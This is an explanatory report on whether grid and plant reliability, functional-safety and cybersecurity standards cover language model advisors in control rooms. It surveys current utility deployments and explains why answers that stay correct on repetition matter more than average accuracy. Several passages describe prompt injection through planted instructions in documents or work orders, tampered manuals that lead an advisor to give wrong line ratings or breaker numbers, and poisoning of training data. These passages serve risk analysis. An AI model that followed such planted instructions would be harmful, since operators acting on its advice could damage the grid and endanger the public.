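# How critical infrastructure reliability and cybersecurity standards apply to language model advisors

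## What is a language model advisor, and which rules could apply to it?

A language model advisor is software built on a large language model that gives information or recommendations to a person, who decides and acts. A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write replies to the text it receives. ChatGPT is a familiar example. In critical infrastructure, the user runs part of a power grid, a chemical plant or a nuclear station, and the advice might concern which procedure applies, what an alarm means or which circuit breaker to open.

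Engineers and regulators have spent decades writing rules for critical infrastructure. They wrote them for equipment whose behaviour an engineer can specify in advance and then test, and for trained people who answer for their decisions. A language model advisor is neither, so it is not obvious whether a given rule covers it, forbids it or has no category for it. The answer depends on details such as what data the advisor receives, where it runs and what happens after the operator accepts its advice.

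### The control room and the equipment behind it

Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US standards agency NIST describes control loops in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a quantity such as pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries it out. Loops run continuously, in cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and most need no human attention.

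Human operators work one layer up. A transmission grid covers a large territory, so its operators work from a control centre through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Small computers at the substations, known as remote terminal units, gather readings and carry out commands. A central server polls them at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and displays the results on the operators' screens. Some devices act without the control centre, such as a protective relay, which monitors the current on a line and opens a breaker when a fault appears. The counterpart in refineries and chemical plants is the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit.

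That leaves the operator to make the judgement calls, often while many alarms are going off. Ordinary weather can set off large numbers of them, as Kroposki showed in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). Kroposki, who directs power systems research at a US national laboratory, placed generative AI next in a line of control room tools that began with the slide rule. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has similar hopes for machine learning in general. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) surveys applications, including real-time recommendations to operators "during critical moments".

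In some monitoring systems, sensors feed a screen and a person decides what to do, so there is no direct connection between measurement and actuator. NIST still counts these systems as OT because their likely purpose is to detect a condition and deal with it. Software that reads live alarms and recommends a response fits that description well, but software that only searches manuals does not.

Engineers often sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which numbers network levels from 0 to 5. One version appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and level 1 the local controllers, including remote terminal units. Level 2 supervises a single process or area and includes SCADA and the operators'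 screens. Level 3 supervises a whole site or region and includes historians, the databases that store past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine on level 4 cannot reach level 2, 1 or 0 directly. A stricter alternative is a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the lower levels and nothing back in.

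CISA and its partners observe that predictive machine learning models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps using data that the operator has exported from lower levels. But they place support for operator decisions at level 3. An advisor that uses live data is therefore hard to place, because its model tends to run at level 4 or 5, or in a vendor's cloud outside the scheme, while its work belongs around level 3.

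### Reliability, functional safety and cybersecurity

Reliability means that the service keeps running. Functional safety means that equipment brings a hazardous process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when something goes wrong. Cybersecurity protects information and computers from people who would read, alter or block them. Any one of these can fail while the other two remain intact or nearly intact.

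A reliability failure on 28 April 2025 cut power to nearly 60 million people in Spain and Portugal, and fully restoring supplies took about 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed a combination of causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that cut their output or disconnected. Voltage rose fast, more generators disconnected, and the system collapsed. Nobody seems to have attacked it, and Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, reported no evidence of a cyberattack, although investigators found weaknesses that someone could exploit in future, according to the Spanish government's *Council of Ministers* (La Moncloa, 2025).

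The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England was a failure of functional safety. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank there was filling with petrol. It had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent high-level switch meant to stop the filling automatically, according to the official report, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*. The gauge had stuck, as it had repeatedly since August. The switch also failed, because it needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position and the supplier had not passed this on, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). Petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded.

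The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that tanks at the depot had operated for months without working high-level switches. Fuel still came in and went out, so until that night the site had looked normal and was reliable by that measure. IChemE adds that the depot had fitted a new type of switch without assessing the change, and that nobody there really understood how it worked.

In the security case, attackers struck the grid connection points of more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025 and damaged the controllers there, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The grid company could no longer communicate with the stations or control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed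 another attack, on a smaller heat and power plant that supplies 50,000 residents. The attackers did stop a steam turbine there for a short time, but the heat supply continued.

NIST warns that the aims of safety and efficiency sometimes conflict with security in system design, and it regards any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Different committees have written different standards for each aim, so a certificate for one is little evidence that a system meets the others. For example, an advisor could run on a server with strict logins and encrypted connections and still tell the operator to open the wrong breaker.

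### How a language model differs from a relay

In the simplest kind of protective relay, an engineer sets a current and a time delay. If the current on the line stays above the setting for longer than the delay, the relay opens the breaker; otherwise it does nothing. A technician can inject a test current, time the response, and expect the same current to produce the same response tomorrow. A control program has many more branches, and real ones contain bugs, but the same input and internal state still produce the same output, and an engineer can read the code to find out why.

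OT practice developed around equipment like this. According to NIST, some systems need deterministic responses, and high availability requires exhaustive testing before deployment. The vendor and the user both test a software update before the user installs it. The technology stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer.

A language model writes its reply one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. According to CISA and its partners, engineers build in this randomness so that the same input does not always produce the same response. A user can often reduce it by setting the software to always choose the most likely piece, though a hosted service's replies may still vary slightly between runs. Repeatable answers make testing easier, but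 they are not necessarily correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Wrong answers are the more serious problem because they can look right. A model can hallucinate, which means it produces a false statement as fluent and specific as a true one, such as a line rating that appears in no manual or a procedure step that nobody wrote. A hallucinated rating is harder to notice than a broken sensor, which often reads zero or runs off the scale.

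The reply also depends on how the operator words the question, so two operators who describe the same overload in different terms may get different advice. A tester can't try every possible wording the way they can work through the settings of a relay.

An advisor's reply also depends on the text it reads besides the question. A control program normally keeps its instructions apart from its data, but a language model takes in both as one stream, so an instruction planted in a document or maintenance note can steer the reply. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and CISA and its partners list it among the risks specific to AI. Any contractor whose work orders the advisor reads has a way to influence it.

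The model can also change while the plant stays the same. A vendor that rents a model to a utility may replace it with a newer version or alter the standing instructions and filters around it, so answers that an engineer checked in March may be different in June. CISA and its partners also describe drift, in which the plant or its data change and an unchanged model becomes less accurate.

In several of these respects, the advisor is more like a colleague than a relay. People also vary from day to day, misremember, and answer differently depending on how a question is worded. The rules address this by requiring that people be trained, examined, certified and held accountable. It is hard to see how most of these requirements could apply to software.

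### Three advisors and one overloaded line

Suppose a storm takes out one of two parallel transmission lines on a hot evening. The remaining line now carries 12 per cent more than it can carry indefinitely, so the wire heats, stretches and sags towards the trees. The operator has perhaps fifteen minutes to shift generation or switch equipment before this line also has to come out of service, which would shift its load onto the next one.

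A procedure search tool uses manuals and procedures to answer questions and has no access to live data. An operator can ask it how long the emergency rating lasts, which actions the procedure permits and whom to call. If the tool quotes a rating from a superseded manual, an operator who has time can open the page and check.

A live advisor reads the current alarms and measurements and recommends an action within minutes. Here it might recommend lowering output at one power station by 80 megawatts and raising it by the same amount at another. If the operator accepts the advice, they make the changes through the usual screens. Checking the advice is harder than checking a quotation, because the operator must redo at least part of the analysis while the line heats up.

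A command-drafting advisor writes a ready-to-run command sequence, with the new generator settings and breaker operations in order. The sequence runs once the operator has read and approved it. This saves minutes that may matter, but the operator no longer enters each command by hand, which is when they might have noticed a wrong breaker number.

In a process plant, the problem might be rising pressure in a distillation column. The procedure search tool would find the instructions for high pressure. The live advisor would read the column's temperatures and flows and suggest cutting the heat, and the command-drafting advisor would prepare the new settings for the plant's control system. The safety instrumented system should still act at its own limit regardless of the advice, unless the plant's owners have connected the advisor to it or started relying on the advisor instead.

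If a pump feeding water to a nuclear station's steam generators failed, the procedure search tool would retrieve the procedure for a lost pump and the relevant limits in the station's licence. The live advisor would read data from the plant computer and propose which procedure applies and what to do first. The command-drafting advisor would write the commands to open the valves and start a standby pump, then hold them until the operator approved. The reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down without waiting for any of these tools.

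Software that acts without approval is not an advisor. But an advisor that drafts commands is in effect automatic if the operator approves every draft without reading it.

### Laws, standards and guidance

The texts that might govern these advisors differ in legal force. A law is binding because a legislature passed it or a regulator issued it under powers the legislature granted. The EU's AI Act and the regulations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are both laws in this sense. A company that ignores them risks being fined or losing its licence.

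A mandatory standard is a technical document that a law makes enforceable. The clearest examples are the reliability standards for the North American grid. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act provides for an electric reliability organisation, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) for that role in 2006. Industry experts draft the standards and FERC approves them. A violation can cost a utility more than $1 million a day.

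Committees of engineers write voluntary standards, which are not binding on their own. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes two that matter here, IEC 62443 on industrial cybersecurity and IEC 61508 on functional safety. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, an insurer can ask for it, and a regulator can treat it as the mark of good practice. NIST, for example, takes for granted that engineers design safety instrumented systems to IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508.

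Guidance is advice from a public body. CISA and its partners state in their disclaimer that all actions under their document are voluntary. NIST's OT guide is also voluntary for private companies, and NIST began revising it in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

| Framework | Who writes it | Is it binding? | What it classifies | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
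| NERC standards | NERC with industry drafting teams; FERC approves | Yes, a mandatory standard | In the security rules, devices and the systems they form, by their effect on the grid | NERC and its regional entities, under FERC |
| IEC 62443 | IEC and the International Society of Automation | No, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Groups of assets, systems and components, by the attacker they must resist | The plant's owner; private certification bodies |
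| IEC 61508 | IEC | No, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Safety functions, by how dependably they must work | Functional safety assessors; private certification bodies |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in functional safety | A joint committee of IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | No, a technical report | The AI technology and the use that a system makes of it | Nobody |
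| US nuclear regulations | NRC | Yes, law | Plant equipment, as safety-related or not | NRC reviewers and inspectors |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper on AI | The US, UK and Canadian regulators | No, guidance | Uses of AI, by consequence of failure and degree of autonomy | Nobody directly |
| Principles for AI in OT | CISA and agencies in seven countries, the US included | No, guidance | Nothing formally; it sorts examples of AI use by Purdue level | Nobody |
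| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Yes, law | Uses of AI, by risk | Mostly the provider itself; national authorities enforce |

Frameworks classify different things, and for an advisor this matters about as much as whether they are binding. NERC's security rules classify the computer that runs the live advisor, based on whether the loss or misuse of that computer could harm the grid within 15 minutes. IEC 61508 classifies functions, so an assessor would ask whether protection against a specified hazard depends on the advice. The EU AI Act classifies software by its intended purpose, in particular whether the provider intended it as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The same advisor can meet one of these tests without meeting the others. Some of the results can also change when the software doesn't, for example if the utility moves it to a different computer or its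 operators come to depend on it.

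## Where do utilities and plants use language models now, and how reliable is the advice?

At the end of 2026, utilities and plants use language models mainly to answer customers' questions, draft routine text and search documents. The tools that read live grid data are trials, concepts or proposals. None of the systems described below writes control commands for an operator to approve, so an advisor that does this is still hypothetical, at least judging by public information.

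The broadest survey is *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It covers electricity transmission and distribution (T&D), and found generative AI mostly in business applications, many of which utilities had built themselves. The British supplier Octopus Energy, for example, has a chatbot that handles 44 per cent of its customer enquiries. A mistake there may produce a wrong bill or alarm a customer needlessly, but it won't overload a power line.

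Most AI that already acts on the grid learns from numerical data to predict numbers, and is not a language model. Entergy Louisiana runs a system that reads smart meters, predicts which transformers are close to failing, and reroutes power or sends out crews. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. ERCOT uses decision trees and similar statistical models to forecast the charge in the state's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers up to a week ahead. The success of these systems is poor evidence that a language model would give an operator sound advice, even though both may be called AI.

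### Assistants that search documents

Southern California Edison has deployed a chatbot called Orca in its network operations centre, where engineers look after the utility's telecommunications equipment, not its power lines. When they ask about a device or a fault ticket, Orca uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's telecom manuals and data for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The answer can therefore rest on the current manual instead of what the model learned in training. It can still be wrong, because the search may retrieve the wrong passage or the model may misread what it is given.

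Orca is mostly a tool for searching procedures, though it also analyzes network trends in real time. Stewart and colleagues want its answers strictly validated because an error in technical guidance could have serious consequences.

Dairyland Power Cooperative has a private platform called VoltWrite, which it also offers to other rural cooperatives. In one use, field inspectors wear augmented-reality glasses linked to the platform. Dairyland promotes VoltWrite as an in-house model that avoids the security risks of public ones. Using an in-house model may keep the utility's data private, but it doesn't affect whether the answers are right.

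Nuclear stations have perhaps the best case for a procedure search tool, because they have decades of operating experience, technical research and regulatory guidance to search. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) starts from the difficulty of finding the right item in this material. Staff also use AI to review component inspection data during maintenance outages. The AI flags, prioritises and summarises, while qualified engineers, inspectors and operators make the decisions, according to *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2026). None of the three example advisors fits this use well, since the AI works on inspection results rather than manuals or live alarms.

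### Assistants that read live data

A trial at CAISO, the California grid operator, comes closer to a live advisor. When a company wants to take a line or generator out of service, CAISO's staff must judge the effect on the grid from structured data and free-form outage reports, often under time pressure. A tool called Genie picks out relevant keywords, links the reports to other data, including weather and SCADA measurements, and presents the result in ordinary language, but the staff still make the decision. Genie's vendor, OATI, announced the project as an operations pilot in which CAISO would evaluate how well the tool analyses diverse datasets.

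Genie consists of several AI agents, each with one task, such as extracting keywords. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains that OATI built it this way to validate each task separately and limit hallucinations. This makes faults easier to find, but Genie could still perform poorly even if each agent tests well. If an answer depended on five agents, each right 98 per cent of the time and failing independently, it would be right only about 90 per cent of the time. OATI planned to test the agents together before integrating them step by step. Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, a short digest of the same story, said integration could happen in December 2025 if Genie cut review times without reducing reliability.

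Genie reads data similar to the live advisor's, but it helps staff schedule outages in advance, while the operator with the overloaded line has fifteen minutes to act.

A closer match is aLLarMa, a concept from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), whose members are mostly utilities. It lets users ask plain-language questions about real-time and stored alarms and operating data, and it explains the results. Through the project, EPRI is asking whether AI can be used safely with such data at all. Explaining an alarm is not quite the same as recommending an action, but an explanation that identifies a particular relay as the cause steers the operator towards a particular response.

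ERCOT has only proposed uses for language models. One is a procedure search tool that employees could use to query ERCOT's internal knowledge about equipment, operating guidelines or compliance. Another is a live advisor that would take in SCADA data and readings from phasor measurement units, which sample the grid many times a second, and recommend emergency actions such as load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system). Few kinds of advice to a grid operator would matter more. Yet ERCOT warns in the same paper that language models have seen little power-system data, lack safety guardrails and do not adapt to physical principles, and that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. I think this warning is a better guide than the proposals to what ERCOT might do soon. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes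 ERCOT's more recent work with MIT, which applies machine learning to planning new grid connections.

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, which may advance some of these ideas, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). In an interview in *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. His view is sensible, but Siemens Energy sells control systems and has a commercial interest in promoting it.

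Some developers leave diagnosis to a program other than a language model. Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID identifies faults such as a biased sensor or failing cooling by comparing a plant's readings with a physics-based model of the plant. NEI Magazine reports that Argonne has tested it on an experimental loop. Stewart and colleagues describe research on cyberattacks against the grid's automatic generation control in which a small classifier detects the attack and a language model only writes the explanation. Engineers can test the detector in the ordinary way, but the explanation can still be wrong.

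| System | Status | Does it read live data? | Who acts on the output | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, Southern California Edison | In use | Some, from the telecom network | Network engineers | Procedure search tool |
| VoltWrite, Dairyland Power | In use | None described | Field inspectors, among others | Procedure search tool |
| Genie, CAISO | Trial | Yes, including SCADA data | Outage staff | Live advisor, but slower |
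| aLLarMa, EPRI | Concept | Yes, alarms and grid data | The person who asks | Live advisor |
| Knowledge gateway, ERCOT | Proposal | Not necessarily | Employees | Procedure search tool |
| Operational decision support, ERCOT | Proposal | Yes, SCADA and phasor data | Control room operators | Live advisor |

### How the Idaho study ranks consequences

Stewart and colleagues also rank how much harm AI could do in different grid applications. They start from the software security group OWASP's list of ten attacks on machine learning systems, which includes feeding a model false inputs and corrupting its training data. For each application, they describe what each attack would do, then rate the consequences on a colour scale from green (lowest) to red. The nine rating criteria include the size and length of an outage, safety, cost, and the utility's ability to reason about its own system.

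Predictive maintenance is rated green because false sensor data would lead to early or missed repairs. Fault location is orange because an attacker who disguised a fault's true position would delay restoration. Autonomous grid control is red because false frequency data could make the system split the grid when nothing was wrong.

These categories are functions, so a language model advisor's colour depends on what it is used for. A live advisor that told crews where to look for a fault would probably belong with fault location. An advisor that drafted commands would move towards red as operators stopped reading the drafts. According to the study, severity depends on how a utility integrates and relies on a system. A bigger limitation for this report is that the ranking is based on attacks, whereas a language model can send a crew to the wrong place without one.

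The study also rates the consequence of doing without AI as high for fault detection, moderate for outage management and low for predictive maintenance, because overworked people are slow and make mistakes too. These are qualitative judgements, but the comparison is fair, since the alternative to an advisor is a tired operator with a thick binder.

Stewart and colleagues suggest running a new system alongside human decision-making for some months, then letting it recommend actions for people to approve. If its recommendations prove correct, say, 99 per cent of the time, the utility could automate specific functions. The figure is only an example, but it shows how readily people judge a system by its average accuracy.

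### What New York has asked its utilities

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every AI use in their operations and their policies for it. The order opens an inquiry and does not report how well any system performs, although the headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit.

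New York's order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. That clearly includes the live advisor and the command-drafting advisor, and probably the procedure search tool. Utilities will have to report twice a year and say whether each system uses classical machine learning or a generative model, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). This should make the inventories more useful than most surveys, which tend not to separate the two.

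The commission's concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration and cyberattacks. The publicly known uses are less risky than those concerns suggest. Consolidated Edison mentions customer service, inspections and mapping, and the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. The commission plans to judge the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance, so a utility could satisfy the commission without showing that an advisor gives correct switching advice.

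An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...". After a wrong switching operation, investigators would need the operator's exact question, the documents and measurements the model received, and the model version to rerun the query under the same conditions.

### Tests of the advice

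There is no standardised way to test whether AI is safe to use on the grid under all scenarios, which Stewart and colleagues list as an operational risk. A utility that wants to know how often a model diagnoses its alarms correctly will probably have to test the model on its own alarms, drawings and procedures.

*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-day trial at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on 1 May 2025. Fourteen teams tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on nuclear research problems such as reactor corrosion, simulation and the analysis of a power increase at a pressurised water reactor. The models were good at surveying literature and planning work, but they gave wrong values for some physical parameters, cited sources incorrectly and gave general answers where the experts needed specific ones.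 No team obtained production-ready code.

This was a workshop in which experts judged the output, so it produced no overall score, and nobody was operating a plant. The models are also old. One team used ChatGPT-4.5, and OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, so the coding failures in particular may be out of date. The teams also could not give the models access to restricted nuclear data and codes, a limit that newer models will not remove. A station that installs its own procedure search tool can supply the documents, but it still has to check that the tool copies the right number from them.

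### Why consistency matters more than average accuracy

Average error is a reasonable measure of a demand forecast, because a forecast that is slightly high at noon and slightly low at six may do little harm. ERCOT even averages the results of several models to get a better forecast. Average error is not a suitable measure of advice about breakers, because good advice at noon does not make up for bad advice at six. Combining models by averaging doesn't work either, since "open breaker 12" and "open breaker 21" have no useful average.

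An average also counts every question equally. Suppose operators ask an advisor 1,000 questions during a pilot, of which 990 are routine and ten concern emergencies. If the advisor answers all the routine questions correctly and gets every emergency question wrong, it scores 99 per cent and meets the Idaho example.

Even when all questions are equally important, two advisors with the same average accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose each is right 97 per cent of the time on a set of 100 questions. The first always fails the same three questions, so a tester can find them and tell operators not to use the tool for them. The second has a 3 per cent chance of failing on any question each time it is asked, so ruling out particular questions wouldn't help. If an operator asks it the same question ten times, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 per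 cent.

Consistency here means answering a question correctly every time it is repeated or reworded. To measure it, a tester asks each question several times in different wordings and passes the tool on that question only if every answer is correct.

Suppose a third advisor always answers 85 questions out of 100 correctly and gets each of the other 15 right four times in five. On a single try it also averages 97 per cent. If a tester asks every question five times and gives credit only when all five answers are correct, the expected score falls to about 90 per cent. A tester who asked each question only once would pass the tool on about 12 of the 15 unreliable questions and see no sign that its answers to those 12 were unreliable.

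A tool that answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another would get an average score of 50%. A utility could not sensibly write such a tool into a procedure, because an operator sees only one answer and does not know which wording the testers tried.

A vendor can reduce the problem by running the model several times and taking the most common answer. If the model gets a question right four times in five, the majority answer from five independent runs would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The runs are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because they use the same model and documents, and a superseded manual would cause errors in all five. If the runs disagree, the software can show the operator the disagreement as a reason to open the page and check.

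## When does an advisor in a grid control room fall under NERC's standards?

NERC's operating standards govern the people who run the grid and the assessments they have to make. An advisor in a grid control room can change how a utility complies with these standards but is not itself subject to them. NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards govern computers. They probably cover a computer that runs a live advisor if operators use the advice to run the grid, although a utility could argue otherwise. They usually don't cover a computer that runs a procedure search tool, unless the utility puts it on a protected network.

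### Which parts of a standard are binding

After FERC approves a standard, NERC can enforce it under FERC's oversight, or FERC can enforce it independently, according to FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). FERC can also order changes to a standard. In an order published in the Federal Register (2013), FERC told NERC to rework a phrase that appeared in 17 security requirements, because companies disagreed about whether it created a new obligation.

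Much of the text in a standard is not enforceable, though. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) distinguish the enforceable requirements and NERC glossary definitions from the unenforceable background and guidelines. (ReliabilityFirst is one of six regional bodies that monitor compliance for NERC.) So the definition that determines whether the CIP standards cover an advisor is binding, but most of the explanation of how to apply it is not.

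### Certified operators and real-time assessments

NERC uses "transmission operator" for a company that runs part of the grid and "system operator" for the person at the desk. The personnel standard PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time positions with system operators who hold a NERC certificate. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so a model could not fill the position even if it passed the exam. PER-005 requires companies to train system operators for specific tasks and, within six months of changing a task, to check that they can perform it. A utility that rewrote its procedure for overloaded lines around a live advisor would probably have to check again that its operators can perform the task.

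Other standards concern what operators know about the state of the grid. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas, must make a real-time assessment every 30 minutes. They use tools such as real-time contingency analysis, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The program takes the current state of the grid and simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn. In the storm example, it should have warned beforehand that losing one of the parallel lines would overload the other.

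TOP-001 requires transmission operators to ensure that a real-time assessment is performed at least every 30 minutes, and IRO-008 requires the same of reliability coordinators. NERC's definition of a real-time assessment lists the inputs it must reflect and allows a third party to supply it, but does not prescribe a type of software. A utility could therefore add a language model to explain the results of its contingency analysis without affecting its compliance. Replacing the analysis with a language model would be much harder to defend, because the utility would have to show that each answer took account of load, generation, outages and equipment ratings.

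TOP-010 and IRO-018 come closest to regulating whether advice is correct. They require a company to have criteria for judging the quality of the data and analysis in its real-time assessments, to show that quality to its system operators, and to deal with any problems. A contingency analysis program can report that its calculation failed to reach a solution, but a language model gives no equally dependable signal. A utility that used a model in its assessments would have to build such a signal itself, perhaps from disagreement between repeated runs. But these requirements apply only to analysis used in those assessments, and a utility could keep an advisor's recommendations separate.

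None of these standards transfers responsibility to the software or its vendor. The standards apply to owners, operators and users of the bulk power system, according to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC filed with the Department of Energy in April 2024. A company that only sells a model is normally none of these. If a system operator opened the wrong breaker on an advisor's recommendation, NERC would pursue the utility, which could at best try to recover its losses under its contract with the vendor.

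### From a computer to an impact rating

CIP-002 sets out how a company decides which of its computers the other CIP standards protect. The company goes through its control centres, substations, power stations and a few other kinds of site, and identifies the computers that matter to each.

The broadest category is the Cyber Asset, which NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) describe as a programmable electronic device, including its hardware, software and data. In the column *CIP low impact from the ground up*, ReliabilityFirst consultant Folkerth takes this to mean anything with a processor chip, though the column's views are not binding. An advisor's Cyber Asset is the server that runs it, and the model and stored manuals count as part of that server's software and data.

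A Cyber Asset is a BES Cyber Asset if it meets the 15-minute test described below. The company then groups its BES Cyber Assets into BES Cyber Systems according to the reliability tasks they perform. It has a lot of freedom in how it groups them, and could treat a live advisor as a system of its own or as part of the energy management system, the main software in a grid control room.

Finally, the company rates each BES Cyber System as high, medium or low impact. NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), a draft of the latest version, bases the rating on the site. High impact covers systems at the control centres of reliability coordinators, and at the more important control centres of other companies. For a balancing authority, which keeps generation and demand equal, one threshold for high impact is 3,000 megawatts of generation. Medium impact covers many of the remaining control centres, transmission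 equipment at 500 kilovolts or more, and systems that could affect at least 1,500 megawatts at a single power station. All other systems are low impact.

A utility therefore can't argue for a lower rating on the grounds that its advisor only gives advice. At a reliability coordinator's control centre, a live advisor that meets the 15-minute test is high impact, like the SCADA system next to it. A failure at a low-impact site can still do serious harm. Folkerth cites the substation fire that left Heathrow Airport without power for 18 hours. That substation would probably have been low impact if NERC's rules had applied to it.

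The company must review its list at least once every 15 calendar months. That is a long interval for an advisor, because the correct classification of its server can change as operators come to rely on the advisor.

### The 15-minute test

A BES Cyber Asset is a Cyber Asset that, if "unavailable, degraded, or misused", would harm certain equipment within 15 minutes of the asset's "required operation, misoperation, or non-operation". The harm counts only if the equipment's own loss, damage or unavailability when needed would affect the reliable operation of the Bulk Electric System.

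On this wording, the 15-minute deadline applies to the harm to the equipment, not to the wider consequences. If bad advice put a major transmission line out of service within 15 minutes, the deadline would be met even if the next line failed an hour later. Folkerth's shorter version, in which the device has a 15-minute impact on the reliability of the grid, leaves out the harm to the equipment and makes the test look narrower than it is.

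An attacker's break-in doesn't start the 15 minutes either. If someone altered a manual in March and the advisor quoted the false passage in July, the 15 minutes would start with the quotation.

The definition also includes a rule that "redundancy of affected Facilities, systems, and equipment shall not be considered", so a utility can't argue, for example, that a spare transformer would take over from the one it lost. *Standard Application Guide CIP-002-5.1* (Bender, Child and colleagues, 2015) extends this principle to computers, on the grounds that duplicate machines usually run similar software, so an attacker who compromises one can probably compromise the other. Two copies of the same language model are an extreme case, because an instruction planted in a shared document could mislead both. The guide isn't binding, but NERC has endorsed it.

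NERC's guidelines also treat the threat and the vulnerability as certain, which leaves only the consequences to assess. An advisor's accuracy in a pilot therefore hardly affects its classification. Advisors that are right 80 and 99 per cent of the time belong in the same category if operators use them in the same way.

NERC chose 15 minutes as a measurable substitute for "real time". Two companies objected that the figure was arbitrary, according to the order in the Federal Register. FERC approved the figure anyway, but ordered a survey of the devices that the 15-minute test included and excluded, and left open the option of revisiting it.

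### The three advisors during an overload

If any of the three advisors crashed while the line was overloading, the operator would still have the alarms, controls and manuals. No advisor would meet the test on unavailability alone, as long as operators could do the work in time without it. They may not always be able to. NERC suggested in its 2024 filing that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. A utility that staffed its control room on that basis would have trouble showing that it could manage without the tool.

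Misuse is more likely to bring an advisor under the standards. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the documents or data each advisor reads. The procedure search tool gives the line's emergency rating as four hours, so the operator waits too long. The live advisor recommends raising output at the wrong power station, which makes the overload worse. The command-drafting advisor puts the wrong breaker number in a sequence, and the operator approves it.

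All three errors could put the line out of service within about 15 minutes, although the false rating might take slightly longer. But in each case a person makes the decision that causes the harm, so the advisor's classification depends on whether the harm still counts as an effect of the advisor.

### Does harm count when a person follows bad advice?

The best evidence that a live advisor falls under NERC's standards is FERC's own account of the test. In the order approving the definition, FERC understood the test to capture "systems that provide input to an operator for real-time operations", as well as systems that trigger automatic operations. A system can therefore meet the test without acting on the grid by itself, and a live advisor fits the first description almost perfectly.

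The usual examples of BES Cyber Assets, which include SCADA and energy management systems, support this reading because these systems show measurements and alarms to people as well as sending commands. A false measurement on a SCADA screen can cause harm in the same way as bad advice, by leading an operator who believes it to do the wrong thing. It would be odd to count false information shown as a number but not false information written as a sentence.

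NERC's older guidelines also list "situational awareness" among the services that keep the grid reliable, and give alarms and contingency analysis as examples. An advisor that explains alarms, like EPRI's aLLarMa concept, helps with this, but that alone does not bring it into scope. The same list includes next-day planning, and Bender and colleagues point out that a device can perform one of these services and still fail the 15-minute test. CAISO's Genie, which helps staff assess planned outages, might be an example.

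A utility could argue that its advisor is out of scope because the definition covers devices whose misuse *would* harm equipment. On this argument, bad advice could cause harm, but a trained and certified operator would normally reject it. The drafters evidently had both words available, since the criterion for large power stations covers systems that *could* cause such harm within 15 minutes.

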